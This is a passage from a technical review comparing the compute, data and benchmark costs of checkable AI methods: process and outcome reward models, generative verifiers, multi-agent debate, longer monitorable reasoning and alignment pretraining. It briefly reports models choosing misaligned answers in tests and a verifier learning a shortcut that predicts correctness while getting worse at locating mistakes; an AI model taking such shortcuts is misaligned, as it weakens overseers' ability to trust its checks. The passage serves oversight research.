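A single Heimdall check of each solution takes about 76 times as many FLOPs as a discriminative score. Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters, which explains much of the difference. The remaining factor of three to four comes mainly from writing out the check.

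On AIME 2025, best-of-32 using only the low-compute verifier solved 60.8% of the problems, while majority voting solved 66.6%. Weighted voting solved 68.8% with about 2% more compute than majority voting. The 2.2-point gain is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, but weighted voting also beat majority voting on the other three benchmarks.

Montgomery and colleagues then compared Heimdall with the discriminative verifier, combining each one's scores with the vote. The discriminative verifier led by 6.1% at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per problem and by 2.5% at 10¹⁶. Heimdall, with two checks per solution, did better only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, slightly more than the compute needed to write 32 solutions. At lower budgets it had too few solutions to check, and a verifier can pick a right answer only if the solver has written one.

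Comparing a generative verifier with one that outputs only a score bears more directly on the negative-tax claim than comparing it with plain voting, because a person can read the generative verifier's written check and disagree with its reasons. At ordinary budgets, the generative verifier was easier to inspect but less accurate, which is a positive tax. The difference in model size complicates this result, because a smaller generative verifier would have left more compute for solutions.

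Even a verifier that only reads solutions can use a lot of compute if it is larger than the model it checks. If the verifier has r times as many parameters as the generator, then, ignoring the prompt, generating and scoring a solution takes 1 + r times as much compute as generating it alone. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter PRM with several smaller generators on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Its compute estimates include the verifier. The next table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks and compute per MATH problem in teraFLOPs (trillions of operations).

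| Generator | Cost of a scored solution | Majority voting over 25 solutions | PRM-weighted voting over 5 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5.7 units | 56.2%, 44.6 teraFLOPs | 54.5%, 52.0 teraFLOPs |
| Gemma3-4B | 2.75 units | 67.0%, 173.4 teraFLOPs | 66.9%, 96.9 teraFLOPs |

With the Qwen generator, matching the compute changes the sign of the tax. When both methods used five solutions, the PRM-weighted vote beat majority voting by 1.5 points, 54.5% to 53.0%. Against a majority vote over 25 solutions, which used slightly less compute, it trailed by 1.7 points. On MATH, the benchmark closest to the PRM's training data, it still led by 1.5 points. With the larger Gemma generator, the PRM added proportionally less compute, and the PRM-weighted vote tied with majority voting while using little more than half the compute.

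Fadeeva and colleagues also propose their own method, in which verifiers guide the generator step by step as it writes. With the Qwen generator and the best of four settings, the method averaged 63.1% and used 15,179 tokens per problem. Majority voting over 25 solutions averaged 56.2% with almost as many tokens, 14,778. But the guided method used an estimated 6.5 times as many FLOPs, assuming its two verifiers share most of their layers. The experiments ran the verifiers separately, which raises the factor to about 10.6. Going from 5 votes to 25 had added 3.2 points. If each further fivefold increase added as much, majority voting with matched compute would gain four or five points and still trail by two or three. So part of the 6.9-point lead would probably remain at equal compute, but the token counts greatly understate how much more compute the guided method uses.

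### Debate between copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning, and revise their answers over a few rounds. A majority vote usually settles the final answer. Debate looks like a natural candidate for a negative tax because the copies examine one another's work in readable text and often do better than a single copy, but they also use more compute. Three copies debating for three rounds produce nine responses, compared with one from a single copy.

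*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared such debates with a majority vote over nine independent answers, using 23 open models and 100 problems per task.

| Task | One answer | Debate, three copies and three rounds | Majority vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
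| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Measured against one answer, debate has a tax of −4.0 points, which is the sum of two terms. With nine answers on both sides, the tax is T = 84.8 − 84.4 = +0.4, and giving the baseline only one answer contributes E(compute) = 80.4 − 84.8 = −4.4. The apparent gain therefore comes entirely from the extra answers. The 0.4-point difference is too small to show that debate is worse than voting. Voting's lead was statistically significant only on CommonsenseQA.

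Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts exceeded the models' context windows without any warning, and correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to a tie. Across 80 teams that combined different models, debate scored about one point lower than a vote over nine answers from those same models.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for results like these. It models each round of debate as an update of the copies' beliefs, in which their average accuracy is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. If 60% of the copies have the right answer, the expected share after another round is still 60%. Accuracy can rise or fall in an individual debate, but on average only the vote improves it.

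Ferreira and colleagues' experiments fit this model imperfectly. Copies corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, and in ten mixed teams a first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%. Further rounds did not improve it. But the first exchange also doubled the number of responses, so voting may again give some of the same benefit.

Other matched comparisons find small differences. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses canceling out. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) concludes that voting does at least as well as debate, but finds that debate still beats a single copy that reasons at length when both write the same number of tokens. There is little sign that debate has a negative tax relative to voting. Whether it has one relative to a single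 long answer remains open, because the finding that debate beats a single copy disagrees with an earlier study by Tran and Kiela.

None of this tests debate as a way for a less informed judge to oversee a better informed system. Ferreira and colleagues note that, in research on oversight, debate has the clearest benefits when participants have unequal information. In their experiments, every copy saw the same question, so no participant had private knowledge to reveal.

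### Reasoning at greater length

Longer visible reasoning gives a person or a monitoring model more to examine, but it takes more compute to produce. According to OpenAI's December 2025 work on monitorability, a developer can replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, keep about the same capability, and get reasoning that is easier to monitor. The extra inference compute counts toward the monitorability tax.

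Compute is again 2PT. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model has a quarter of another's parameters but writes six times as many tokens. It uses 6/4 = 1.5 times the compute, a tax of 50%. At four times as many tokens, the two models would use equal compute. A comparison that matched only accuracy would show no tax in either case. One that matched only tokens would cut the small model off early and make it look less capable than it is.

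A developer might also try training a model to make its reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), further training substantially restored the monitorability of models that had lost it, including models whose reasoning had been compressed. The developer saves most of the extra compute if the repaired reasoning stays short, but not if it grows back to its former length.

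Kim and Lee's translator, which rewrites a solver's answer in a checkable form, is a milder case. If the translator is as large as the solver and writes no more text, each answer takes at most about twice the solver's compute. Using that extra compute for a majority vote between two solver answers would not improve expected accuracy, because the answers either agree or tie, and a tie would be broken at random. A majority-vote baseline would therefore leave the measured tax of 0.1 points unchanged on average, but a baseline that used the extra compute for longer reasoning or a larger model might increase it.

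### FLOPs, tokens, time or money

A researcher could truthfully call Ferreira and colleagues' comparison of debate with voting matched or badly unmatched, depending on how compute is measured. Debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as voting, but it processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long, because each copy had to reread the others' responses in every round.

Generated tokens are a fair unit of compute when one model generates all the text and neither method reprocesses much of it. They don't work for debate or for the guided method of Fadeeva and colleagues, where most of the compute goes to verifiers that generate no text. FLOPs handle both problems because they include the compute used to process text as well as generate it, and they give a token from a large model more weight than one from a small model. They also don't depend on the hardware, so they are suitable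 for scientific comparisons between methods.

FLOPs are a poor guide to waiting time, however. Writing one token after another often leaves a processor waiting for data from memory, while reading a finished text is fast. The discriminative verifier of Montgomery and colleagues uses 2% as many FLOPs as the solver but takes only 0.1% as much time. Solutions can also be written in parallel. Their solver took 273 seconds to write one solution and 288 seconds to write four, so a vote over four solutions used four times the FLOPs but only about 6% more time. Debate rounds can't run in parallel, because each one depends on the previous one. Latency is the right unit when a user is waiting, or when a monitor has to approve an action before an AI agent takes it. Papers that report latency should also state the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests, since a busy server has no idle capacity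 for extra solutions.

Price is the measure closest to Leike's argument about competition, because customers compare what they pay. Montgomery and colleagues argue that providers ultimately price compute by time, not by FLOPs. A provider may also charge different rates for reading and writing. Suppose it charges a fifth as much for a token the model reads as for one it writes, and the questions are short enough to ignore. The debates would then cost about 1.5 times as much as the votes, even though they use 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Because providers revise their prices, a paper that states the tax in dollars also needs to report token counts so that readers can recalculate it.

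## Unequal training compute, data and labels

Two methods can use the same compute per answer but have been trained very differently. A checkable method may have had more human labeling time, more training compute, more training examples, or help from a stronger model. A comparison needs to count these four resources separately because one can replace another. OpenAI's 800,000 human labels were an obvious advantage over a baseline that had none. Researchers who replace the labelers with extra sampling or a larger model's judgments give the checkable method an advantage that is harder to see.

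### What an automatic step label costs

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes Monte Carlo estimation, a way to label solution steps without human annotators. A model continues a solution from a given step several times, and a program checks the final answers. If the continuations often reach the correct answer, the step gets a good label.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, sampled 15 solutions per problem and, for their Monte Carlo labels, eight continuations from each step. If a solution has eight steps, one problem requires

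15 × 8 × 8 = 960

continuations. An ORM needs only the 15 original solutions and a program to check their answers.

The figure of 960 overstates the difference in compute, because a continuation writes only the steps that are still missing. The last step needs no continuation at all, since the answer is already there. If a solution has n equally long steps, the continuations from the first n − 1 of them are on average half a solution long. With k continuations from each of these steps, writing and labeling a solution costs

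1 + k(n − 1)/2

times as much as writing it. For eight steps and eight continuations this is 29, so the labeled data for one problem cost as much as 435 solutions instead of 15. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, report a similar gap. They count 80 continuations for a ten-step solution, but when they added up the FLOPs for collecting data and training, Monte Carlo labels cost 38.8 times as much as outcome labels. The formula gives 37 for ten steps.

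A binary search further reduces the number of continuations needed. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) first samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If none reaches the correct answer, the first mistake is probably in the first half, and the search continues there. Eight steps require about three such checks, or 360 continuations per problem. The search finds only the first mistake, but Lightman and colleagues also trained their PRM only on steps up to the first mistake.

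Researchers can also reuse the continuations as training data for the ORM, because each one, joined to the steps before it, is a complete solution with a known final answer. The baseline then benefits from most of the extra compute without further sampling, although solutions that share their opening steps are less varied than independent ones.

The labels take a lot of compute to produce, and they are also noisy. Under one common rule, a step counts as correct if any of its continuations reaches the right answer. If the model recovers from a mistaken step one time in ten, then with eight continuations that step is labeled correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%. Using the share of successful continuations as the label avoids this, but then a correct step in a very hard problem gets a low label because the model usually fails later. Both rules measure whether a step tends to lead to the right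 answer, while a person checking the reasoning would want to know whether the step itself is correct.

### Whether the extra compute pays

Yuan and colleagues compared Monte Carlo step labels with a better use of outcome labels. They trained a language model on whole solutions, labeled only as right or wrong, and defined the score of a solution y as

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens. Each step contributes its own share of the score, so the method can score steps without step labels.

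They tested the reward models on MATH500 with solutions from three language models, choosing among 4, 16 and 64 candidates. Averaged over these nine tests, their own version of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems and solutions, scored 47.8%. Four ways of training the outcome-labeled model scored 50.4%, 49.4%, 48.4% and 45.7%. Picking the best of the four after seeing the test results would exaggerate the advantage, but their average, 48.5%, is still higher than Math-Shepherd's score. Compared with that average, Monte Carlo step labels have a small positive performance tax of 0.7 points, and they cost about 39 times as much to develop.

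When Yuan and colleagues continued training their best model on Monte Carlo step labels, its average fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and a better training algorithm might have made better use of them. Their method also moves some computation to test time. Scoring uses both the trained model and the reference model, which raised total best-of-N time by 10% to 50%, though they could often drop the reference model with little loss.

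Human labels look more valuable when the task is to find a mistake. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 56.5 on ProcessBench, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels scores 28.9. But *FreePRM* (2025) reports 53.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained without step labels. Most of the gap may therefore come from the poor quality of the automatic labels.

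### When a stronger model writes the labels

Chen and colleagues used Monte Carlo estimation for one of their two kinds of label. For the other, they had each step checked for correctness by DeepSeek-V3, a model far larger than the 3- to 8-billion-parameter models they were training. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) also used both methods, with 16 continuations per step for the Monte Carlo estimates and OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate steps as good, neutral or bad.

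If a reward model trained on such labels beats an ORM, the gain may be distillation, the transfer of a stronger model's knowledge to a weaker one through training data. A developer with access to the stronger model, the teacher, could have used it to improve the baseline too. Having the teacher supply outcome labels for the same solutions splits the gain in two:

gain = [P(teacher's step labels) − P(teacher's outcome labels)] + [P(teacher's outcome labels) − P(ordinary outcome labels)]

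The first bracket is the value of feedback on each step, and the second is the stronger-teacher error. In an invented example, these reward models pick the right answer 67% of the time with teacher step labels, 65% with teacher outcome labels and 60% with ordinary outcome labels. Of the apparent 7-point gain, 2 points come from step feedback and 5 from the stronger teacher. Lightman and colleagues controlled for the teacher in their small experiment by using their large PRM to supply both step and outcome labels.

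Training the baseline on the teacher's verdicts is a weaker control when a program already grades the final answers well. The verdicts then add little except to catch solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, while the teacher's step labels still contain a good deal of mathematical information. If the aim is to train a model that writes solutions, a stricter control is to have the teacher write worked solutions to the same problems, at the same length as its step judgments, and train the baseline on those.

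The results of Chen and colleagues allow a rough comparison of label sources. The next table gives average accuracy when each reward model chose among 128, 256 and 512 solutions on three mathematics benchmarks. According to the paper, the ordinary PRM was trained on labels from DeepSeek-V3. The last column gives results for Chen and colleagues' own method, which adds a second score for the chance of eventual success.

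| Starting model | ORM | Monte Carlo step labels | DeepSeek-V3 step labels | DeepSeek-V3 labels and chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.9% | 59.0% | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.1% |

The teacher's labels improved on Monte Carlo labels by 0.9, 0.0 and 0.2 points, so access to DeepSeek-V3 seems to have mattered little here. Combining the two scores helped more, beating the ORM by 2.1 to 3.8 points. But the results don't include an ORM trained on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, or one given as much sampling as the Monte Carlo labels needed, so we can't tell how large the gains would be over either.

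A teacher may matter more for locating mistakes. EurusPRM, another published reward model, scored 34.5 on ProcessBench after training on outcome labels and 46.6 after a second stage that added labels from a stronger teacher model. The second stage also added training, so the 12.1-point gain is an upper estimate of the teacher's contribution only if the extra training did not lower the score.

### Rewarding progress

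Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the strongest case that step rewards save compute. They note that earlier automatic PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1–2% when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Those PRMs scored a step by the chance of success after it, whereas Setlur and colleagues reward the change in that chance. If a solution has a 30% chance of success before a step and 50% after it, the step earns +0.20, even if the attempt later fails.

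The chance of success is the chance that a second model, the prover, succeeds when it finishes the solution from a given point. If the prover is the model being trained, these rewards lead to the same updates as outcome rewards. If the prover is so strong that it succeeds from any point, every step earns a reward of about zero. The best provers were between these two cases. For choosing among solutions, the starting model was a good prover when it was allowed four attempts and the best one was kept.

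The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. Setlur and colleagues chose answers with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. They report accuracy more than 8% higher than best-of-N with an ORM at equal test-time compute, or the same accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less compute. The body of the paper instead gives a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest. In reinforcement learning, they report the same accuracy after five to six times less training, and a final accuracy more than 6% higher.

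Better labels explain only part of the search result. When Setlur and colleagues used the new verifier only to rank finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, the gain over the ORM was about 4%. The rest came from searching step by step, which an ORM trained only on complete solutions is poorly suited to guide.

The main text defines the savings in terms of test-time compute for search and training iterations for reinforcement learning. The search figure includes the additional steps that beam search samples. Neither figure includes the sampling that produced the verifier's training data, for which the prover writes seed solutions and then continues them from every step. In the search comparison, both sides require part of this sampling, because the paper describes the same kind of data collection for the outcome verifier. In reinforcement learning, a program can supply the outcome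 reward directly, so only the step rewards require this sampling.

Whether the method saves compute overall depends on how often a developer reuses the verifier. In an invented example, outcome rewards need 600,000 sampled solutions to reach some accuracy and progress rewards need 100,000. The verifier's training labels come from 2,000 problems, with 15 eight-step solutions each and eight continuations per step. The continuations for each solution add up to the length of 28 full solutions, so labeling takes as much compute as sampling 2,000 × 15 × 28 = 840,000 solutions, not counting the original ones. Each training run saves 500,000 solutions, so the developer saves compute overall only by using the verifier in at least two runs.

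In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Its continuations take about two-ninths as much compute as equally long ones from the 9-billion-parameter model. The small prover's success counts against distillation as the explanation, because it was weaker than the 9-billion-parameter model it helped to train.

The gain is evidence that detailed feedback helps, but it doesn't easily support a claim about safety. Setlur and colleagues reject the view that step rewards should mainly measure correctness. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. Rewarding such steps whenever they raise the prover's chances of success may be efficient without making the reasoning easier to check.

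### Turning outcomes into step rewards

The theorem of Jia and colleagues suggests that a developer could avoid buying step labels altogether. Their procedure divides a set of outcome-labeled solutions in half. On the first half, it fits a reward function whose step rewards add up to the observed outcomes as closely as possible. That function then fills in step rewards for the second half, and any reinforcement learning algorithm designed for step rewards can use the result. The additional error is at most the bound given earlier, with its coverage term C defined as

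C = max [d_new(s, a) / d_old(s, a)]

Here s is a situation, a is a step taken in it, and d is the probability that a model reaches that situation and takes that step. The old model wrote the training solutions, the new model is the one to evaluate, and the maximum runs over all situations and steps. If the new model takes some step four times as often as the old one, C is at least 4. If it takes a step that the old one never took, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

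Earlier analyses of outcome supervision compared the probabilities of whole solutions, which can differ greatly between models. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of eight steps, it is 2⁸ = 256 times as likely to produce that solution. C can be much smaller because it adds up all the routes to the same situation, such as the different sequences of moves that lead to one position in a board game. Jia and colleagues proved that this milder condition is enough for outcome data.

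Language models lose most of that benefit. A language model's situation is all the text so far, so its last situation contains the entire solution and C is again 256. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as a step when they discuss a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and their reason also applies to the main theorem. The number of solutions needed grows in proportion to C, so raising C from 2 to 256 multiplies that number by 128.

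This does not favor process supervision, whose standard guarantees depend on the same coverage term. The theorem rules out an exponential shortage of information in outcome labels as an explanation for a gap between the two methods. It still allows large differences at realistic sample sizes, and it assumes that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one. Jia and colleagues attribute any observed gap to algorithms, which is a reasonable conjecture but goes beyond their proof.

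The guarantee also concerns a model's expected total reward, not the reward of each step. A fitted function can overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3, and still get the total right. These errors are harmless when choosing the best solution but a serious problem when looking for the mistaken step. In experiments, Yuan and colleagues' method chose answers well with outcome labels alone, but a later reimplementation with about 197,000 training solutions scored only 41.5 on ProcessBench, which tests finding mistakes.

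A second theorem by Jia and colleagues supports the design of progress rewards, which score each step by how much it changes a prover's chance of success. If the estimates are exact, these rewards have the same optimal model as the outcome reward, whichever prover is used. The choice of prover therefore affects how quickly training reaches that optimum, and Setlur and colleagues found their gains in this speed. Using the chance of success itself as the step reward can lead to a worse model.

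### A step checker from 3,200 outcome labels

The reimplementation comes from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, whose own method, TIPS, trains a model to find mistakes using outcome labels. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step, and then predicts whether the answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward directly, but a model that checks the steps carefully tends to judge the answer better, so training reinforces careful checking.

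The next table compares methods that all started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, either instruction-tuned or reasoning. The last column gives each method's accuracy in choosing among eight solutions, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. A majority vote scored 67.8% on the same measure.

| Starting model and training | Labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, prompted only | None | 63.8 | 71.6% |
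| Instruct, Monte Carlo PRM | Automatic step labels | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| Instruct, method of Yuan and colleagues | About 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| Instruct, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 | 72.8% |
| Reasoning, prompted only | None | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Reasoning, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 | 73.3% |

In the first row, a model that wrote out a check without any training on the 3,200 labels already beat the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. Over that baseline, TIPS gained 13.9 and 24.9 points at finding mistakes but only 1.2 and 0.5 at choosing answers. The 3,200 labels strengthened an ability that the models had acquired in earlier training, which took far more resources, so the label count is a poor measure of the resources needed to create the checker.

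Much of the advantage depends on written reasoning. When the instruct model had to output its labels directly, the same training added only 0.7 points on ProcessBench. The written checks averaged 1,829 tokens, compared with 48 for the direct labels, so the method needs fewer labels but uses more compute at test time.

As a control, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same instruct model to solve mathematics problems. Its ProcessBench score stayed at about 63, so learning to solve problems does not explain the gain. TIPS left the instruct model's score on AIME 2026 at 53.3% and lowered its score on another competition from 36.4% to 31.8%, while the reasoning model improved by 0.8 and 1.6 points on the two competitions. These competitions are small, but the results show no sign that training a model to check solutions makes it much better at writing them.

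The readable checks are useful but far from reliable. Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined the instruct version's output on 60 solutions. The model correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in 47 cases and explained the problem accurately in 38 of those. Weaker starting models can also learn a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting whether the answer was right even after it started getting worse at locating mistakes.

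A 2026 paper claiming that the benefits of step labels exceed the cost of collecting them has to show that training on them beats TIPS and the method of Yuan and colleagues, not just a plain outcome reward model (ORM).

### Safety text added during pretraining

Training data can also differ long before anyone trains a reward model. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether text about well-behaved AI systems makes a language model behave better. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer documents, a stage they call midtraining. They also trained some models on synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want.

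On questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer, the baseline chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time, and the model with safety text throughout its training chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%.

To measure capability, the researchers gave all the models the same further training in following instructions and tested them on seven benchmarks. The token counts in the table come from the paper's description of its models.

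| Model | Safety text | Total pretraining and midtraining tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 550 billion | 0.49 |
| Text about AI removed | None | 550 billion | 0.48 |
| Safety text throughout | 5.5 billion | 555.5 billion | 0.45 |
| Safety text in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 550.5 billion | 0.47 |
| Safety text after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 551 billion | 0.47 |

The researchers added the safety text to the ordinary text without replacing any of it, so the safer models trained on up to 1% more tokens than the baseline. For the model in the last row, they also repeated half a billion tokens of earlier text. For the filtered model, they removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

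The safer models scored 2 to 4 points lower even though their extra tokens should slightly favor them, so the measured tax is positive, and matching the token totals would be unlikely to reverse it. The losses varied by task. With safety text throughout, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on easy science questions and from 0.66 to 0.55 on questions about everyday physical situations, but stayed at 0.62 on following instructions. The two models that got the safety text late scored slightly above the baseline on GSM8K but lost 6 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

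Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be chance. The baseline also started from an existing checkpoint, and the researchers note that the model given safety text throughout training saw its data in a different order. The makers of the ordinary web text had tuned it on several of these benchmarks, and the researchers suggest it may have suited the benchmarks so well that almost any addition would lower the scores.

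Training a control model on an equal amount of synthetic text about subjects unrelated to AI could test that suggestion, because it would separate the effect of the safety content from the effects of synthetic text and extra training. The control text would need to come from the same language models that wrote the safety documents. Those were several stronger models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the safer models also learned from their writing. The experiment already includes a similar control, a model trained on the same quantity of synthetic stories about AI systems behaving badly, but the paper's main comparison of capability scores leaves it out.

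## Choosing benchmarks and reporting selectively

Even when two methods get equal resources, the choice of tests can decide which one looks better. Researchers may test only on tasks where they expect their method to win, or they may test widely and publish mainly the wins. Selective reporting makes chance differences look like gains, and larger tests and full publication reduce this error. Narrow testing can still mislead under those conditions, because the true tax on the tested tasks may differ from the tax elsewhere. Both practices contribute to E(benchmark).

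### Reporting the best three of ten

Suppose a checkable method and its baseline are equally good. A team compares them on ten independent benchmarks, and noise gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average the largest of the ten differences lies 1.54 standard deviations above zero, the next 1.00 and the third 0.66. If the team publishes only those three, the expected average gain is

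1.5 × (1.54 + 1.00 + 0.66)/3 ≈ 1.6 points

although the true tax is zero.

| Benchmarks run | Apparent gain, best one | Apparent gain, average of best three | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points | 0 |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | 0 |

If a method has no true effect, a team that tests it on ten benchmarks has a chance of 1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 95%, of getting at least three wins to report. If each benchmark's result has a standard error of 1.5 points, a reader who sees only the best three would calculate a standard error of 1.5/√3 ≈ 0.87 points for their average and conclude that the gain is nearly two standard errors from zero. Selection can also hide a real loss. If the true tax were 1 point on every benchmark, the best three would still show an average gain of about 0.6 points.

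Real benchmarks are rarely independent, because one lucky training run can raise all ten scores. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5, selection adds about 1.1 points instead of 1.6. But publishing all ten results doesn't remove the shared luck from the average, and only retraining can reveal it.

### Process reward models outside mathematics

Most of the evidence for PRMs comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage of PRMs extends to other subjects by comparing discriminative and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM. The generative ORM judges the whole solution at once, while the generative PRM judges one step at a time and stops at the first mistake.

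For mathematics, they trained all four reward models on PRM800K and had each choose among 16 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found. But both generative models beat both discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. So even in mathematics, process supervision had a negative tax only among the discriminative models, which don't write out their checks.

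For the wider test, Lee and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from 14 domains, including law, health, history and engineering. Every reward model started from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and was trained on solutions to 5,750 questions. It then chose among 16 solutions to each of 2,063 other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
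|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

Process supervision has an average tax of +0.2 points among the discriminative models, which is practically zero, and +3.7 among the generative ones. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive. That is a little harsh for 16 solutions, where it matches both discriminative models on average, but with four it trails them by more than a point. The generative models also used different amounts of compute. Both wrote ten checks of each solution, but the ORM took 1.87 times as long because it didn't stop at the first mistake. In the same time the PRM could have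 written almost 19 checks, which might have closed some of the gap.

Lee and colleagues give two explanations. One is that a PRM's errors compound over the steps. Suppose a PRM accepts a correct step 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then accepts every step of a flawless five-step solution 90% of the time, but every step of a flawless 30-step solution only 55% of the time. They prove a more general result about the logarithm of the PRM's score, whose expected squared error is at least

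(σ² − 2kρ) × H

Here H is the number of steps and σ² is the average variance of the error on a step. The term 2kρ allows for errors that partly cancel, where k is how many steps apart two related errors can be and ρ limits how strongly they offset each other. An ORM's error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on H. But the proof assumes that an ORM's random error stays bounded however long the solution is, so it can't show that ORMs handle long solutions better.

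The measurements are better evidence. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right. Across the 14 domains, the generative PRM gained less over majority voting where solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.61), while the discriminative PRM's gain was almost unrelated to solution length (−0.06).

The other explanation is noise in the step labels. People labeled the steps in PRM800K, but a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labeled those for MMLU-Pro. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM became much less accurate. The generative PRM tolerated this noise better but lost training data. Its training set included a written check only if the verdicts matched the step labels, and only 28% of checks passed this filter, compared with 51% for the generative ORM. That left 94,156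 examples for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM, and the filter removed long solutions most often. In mathematics the two training sets were nearly equal, at 35,666 and 34,286.

So the process method may simply have had too few resources outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues ran several experiments that help test this, using solutions from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Discriminative PRM | Generative PRM |
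|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| Step labels revised by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.6% | 64.8% |
| Looser filter for written checks | Not applicable | 64.8% |
| Best of two other training settings | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| ORM of the same kind, for comparison | 65.4% | 70.0% |

Poor labels may have lowered the discriminative PRM's scores. Revising the labels took it from matching the ORM to scoring 1.2 points higher, although a parsing problem limited the revision to about 60% of them. The gain is uncertain because the paper's scores for the same original models differ by up to 0.7 points between tables.

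A shortage of data explains little of the gap for the generative PRM. The looser filter accepted 45.5% of the written checks, nearly as many as the ORM's filter, but closed only about a tenth of the 5.8-point gap. Neither change gave the PRMs human labels, which they had in mathematics. A fair test would need human step labels for at least some of the other domains. If only lawyers and doctors can supply them, their pay is part of the method's development tax.

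The labeling instructions created another mismatch. Llama-3.1-70B was to mark a step as bad if it was wrong, hard to verify or off topic, or if it led to a dead end. A PRM trained on these labels learns partly to prefer reasoning that is easy to check, but a test that counts only right answers doesn't measure how easy the reasoning is to check.

### A lead in tool use

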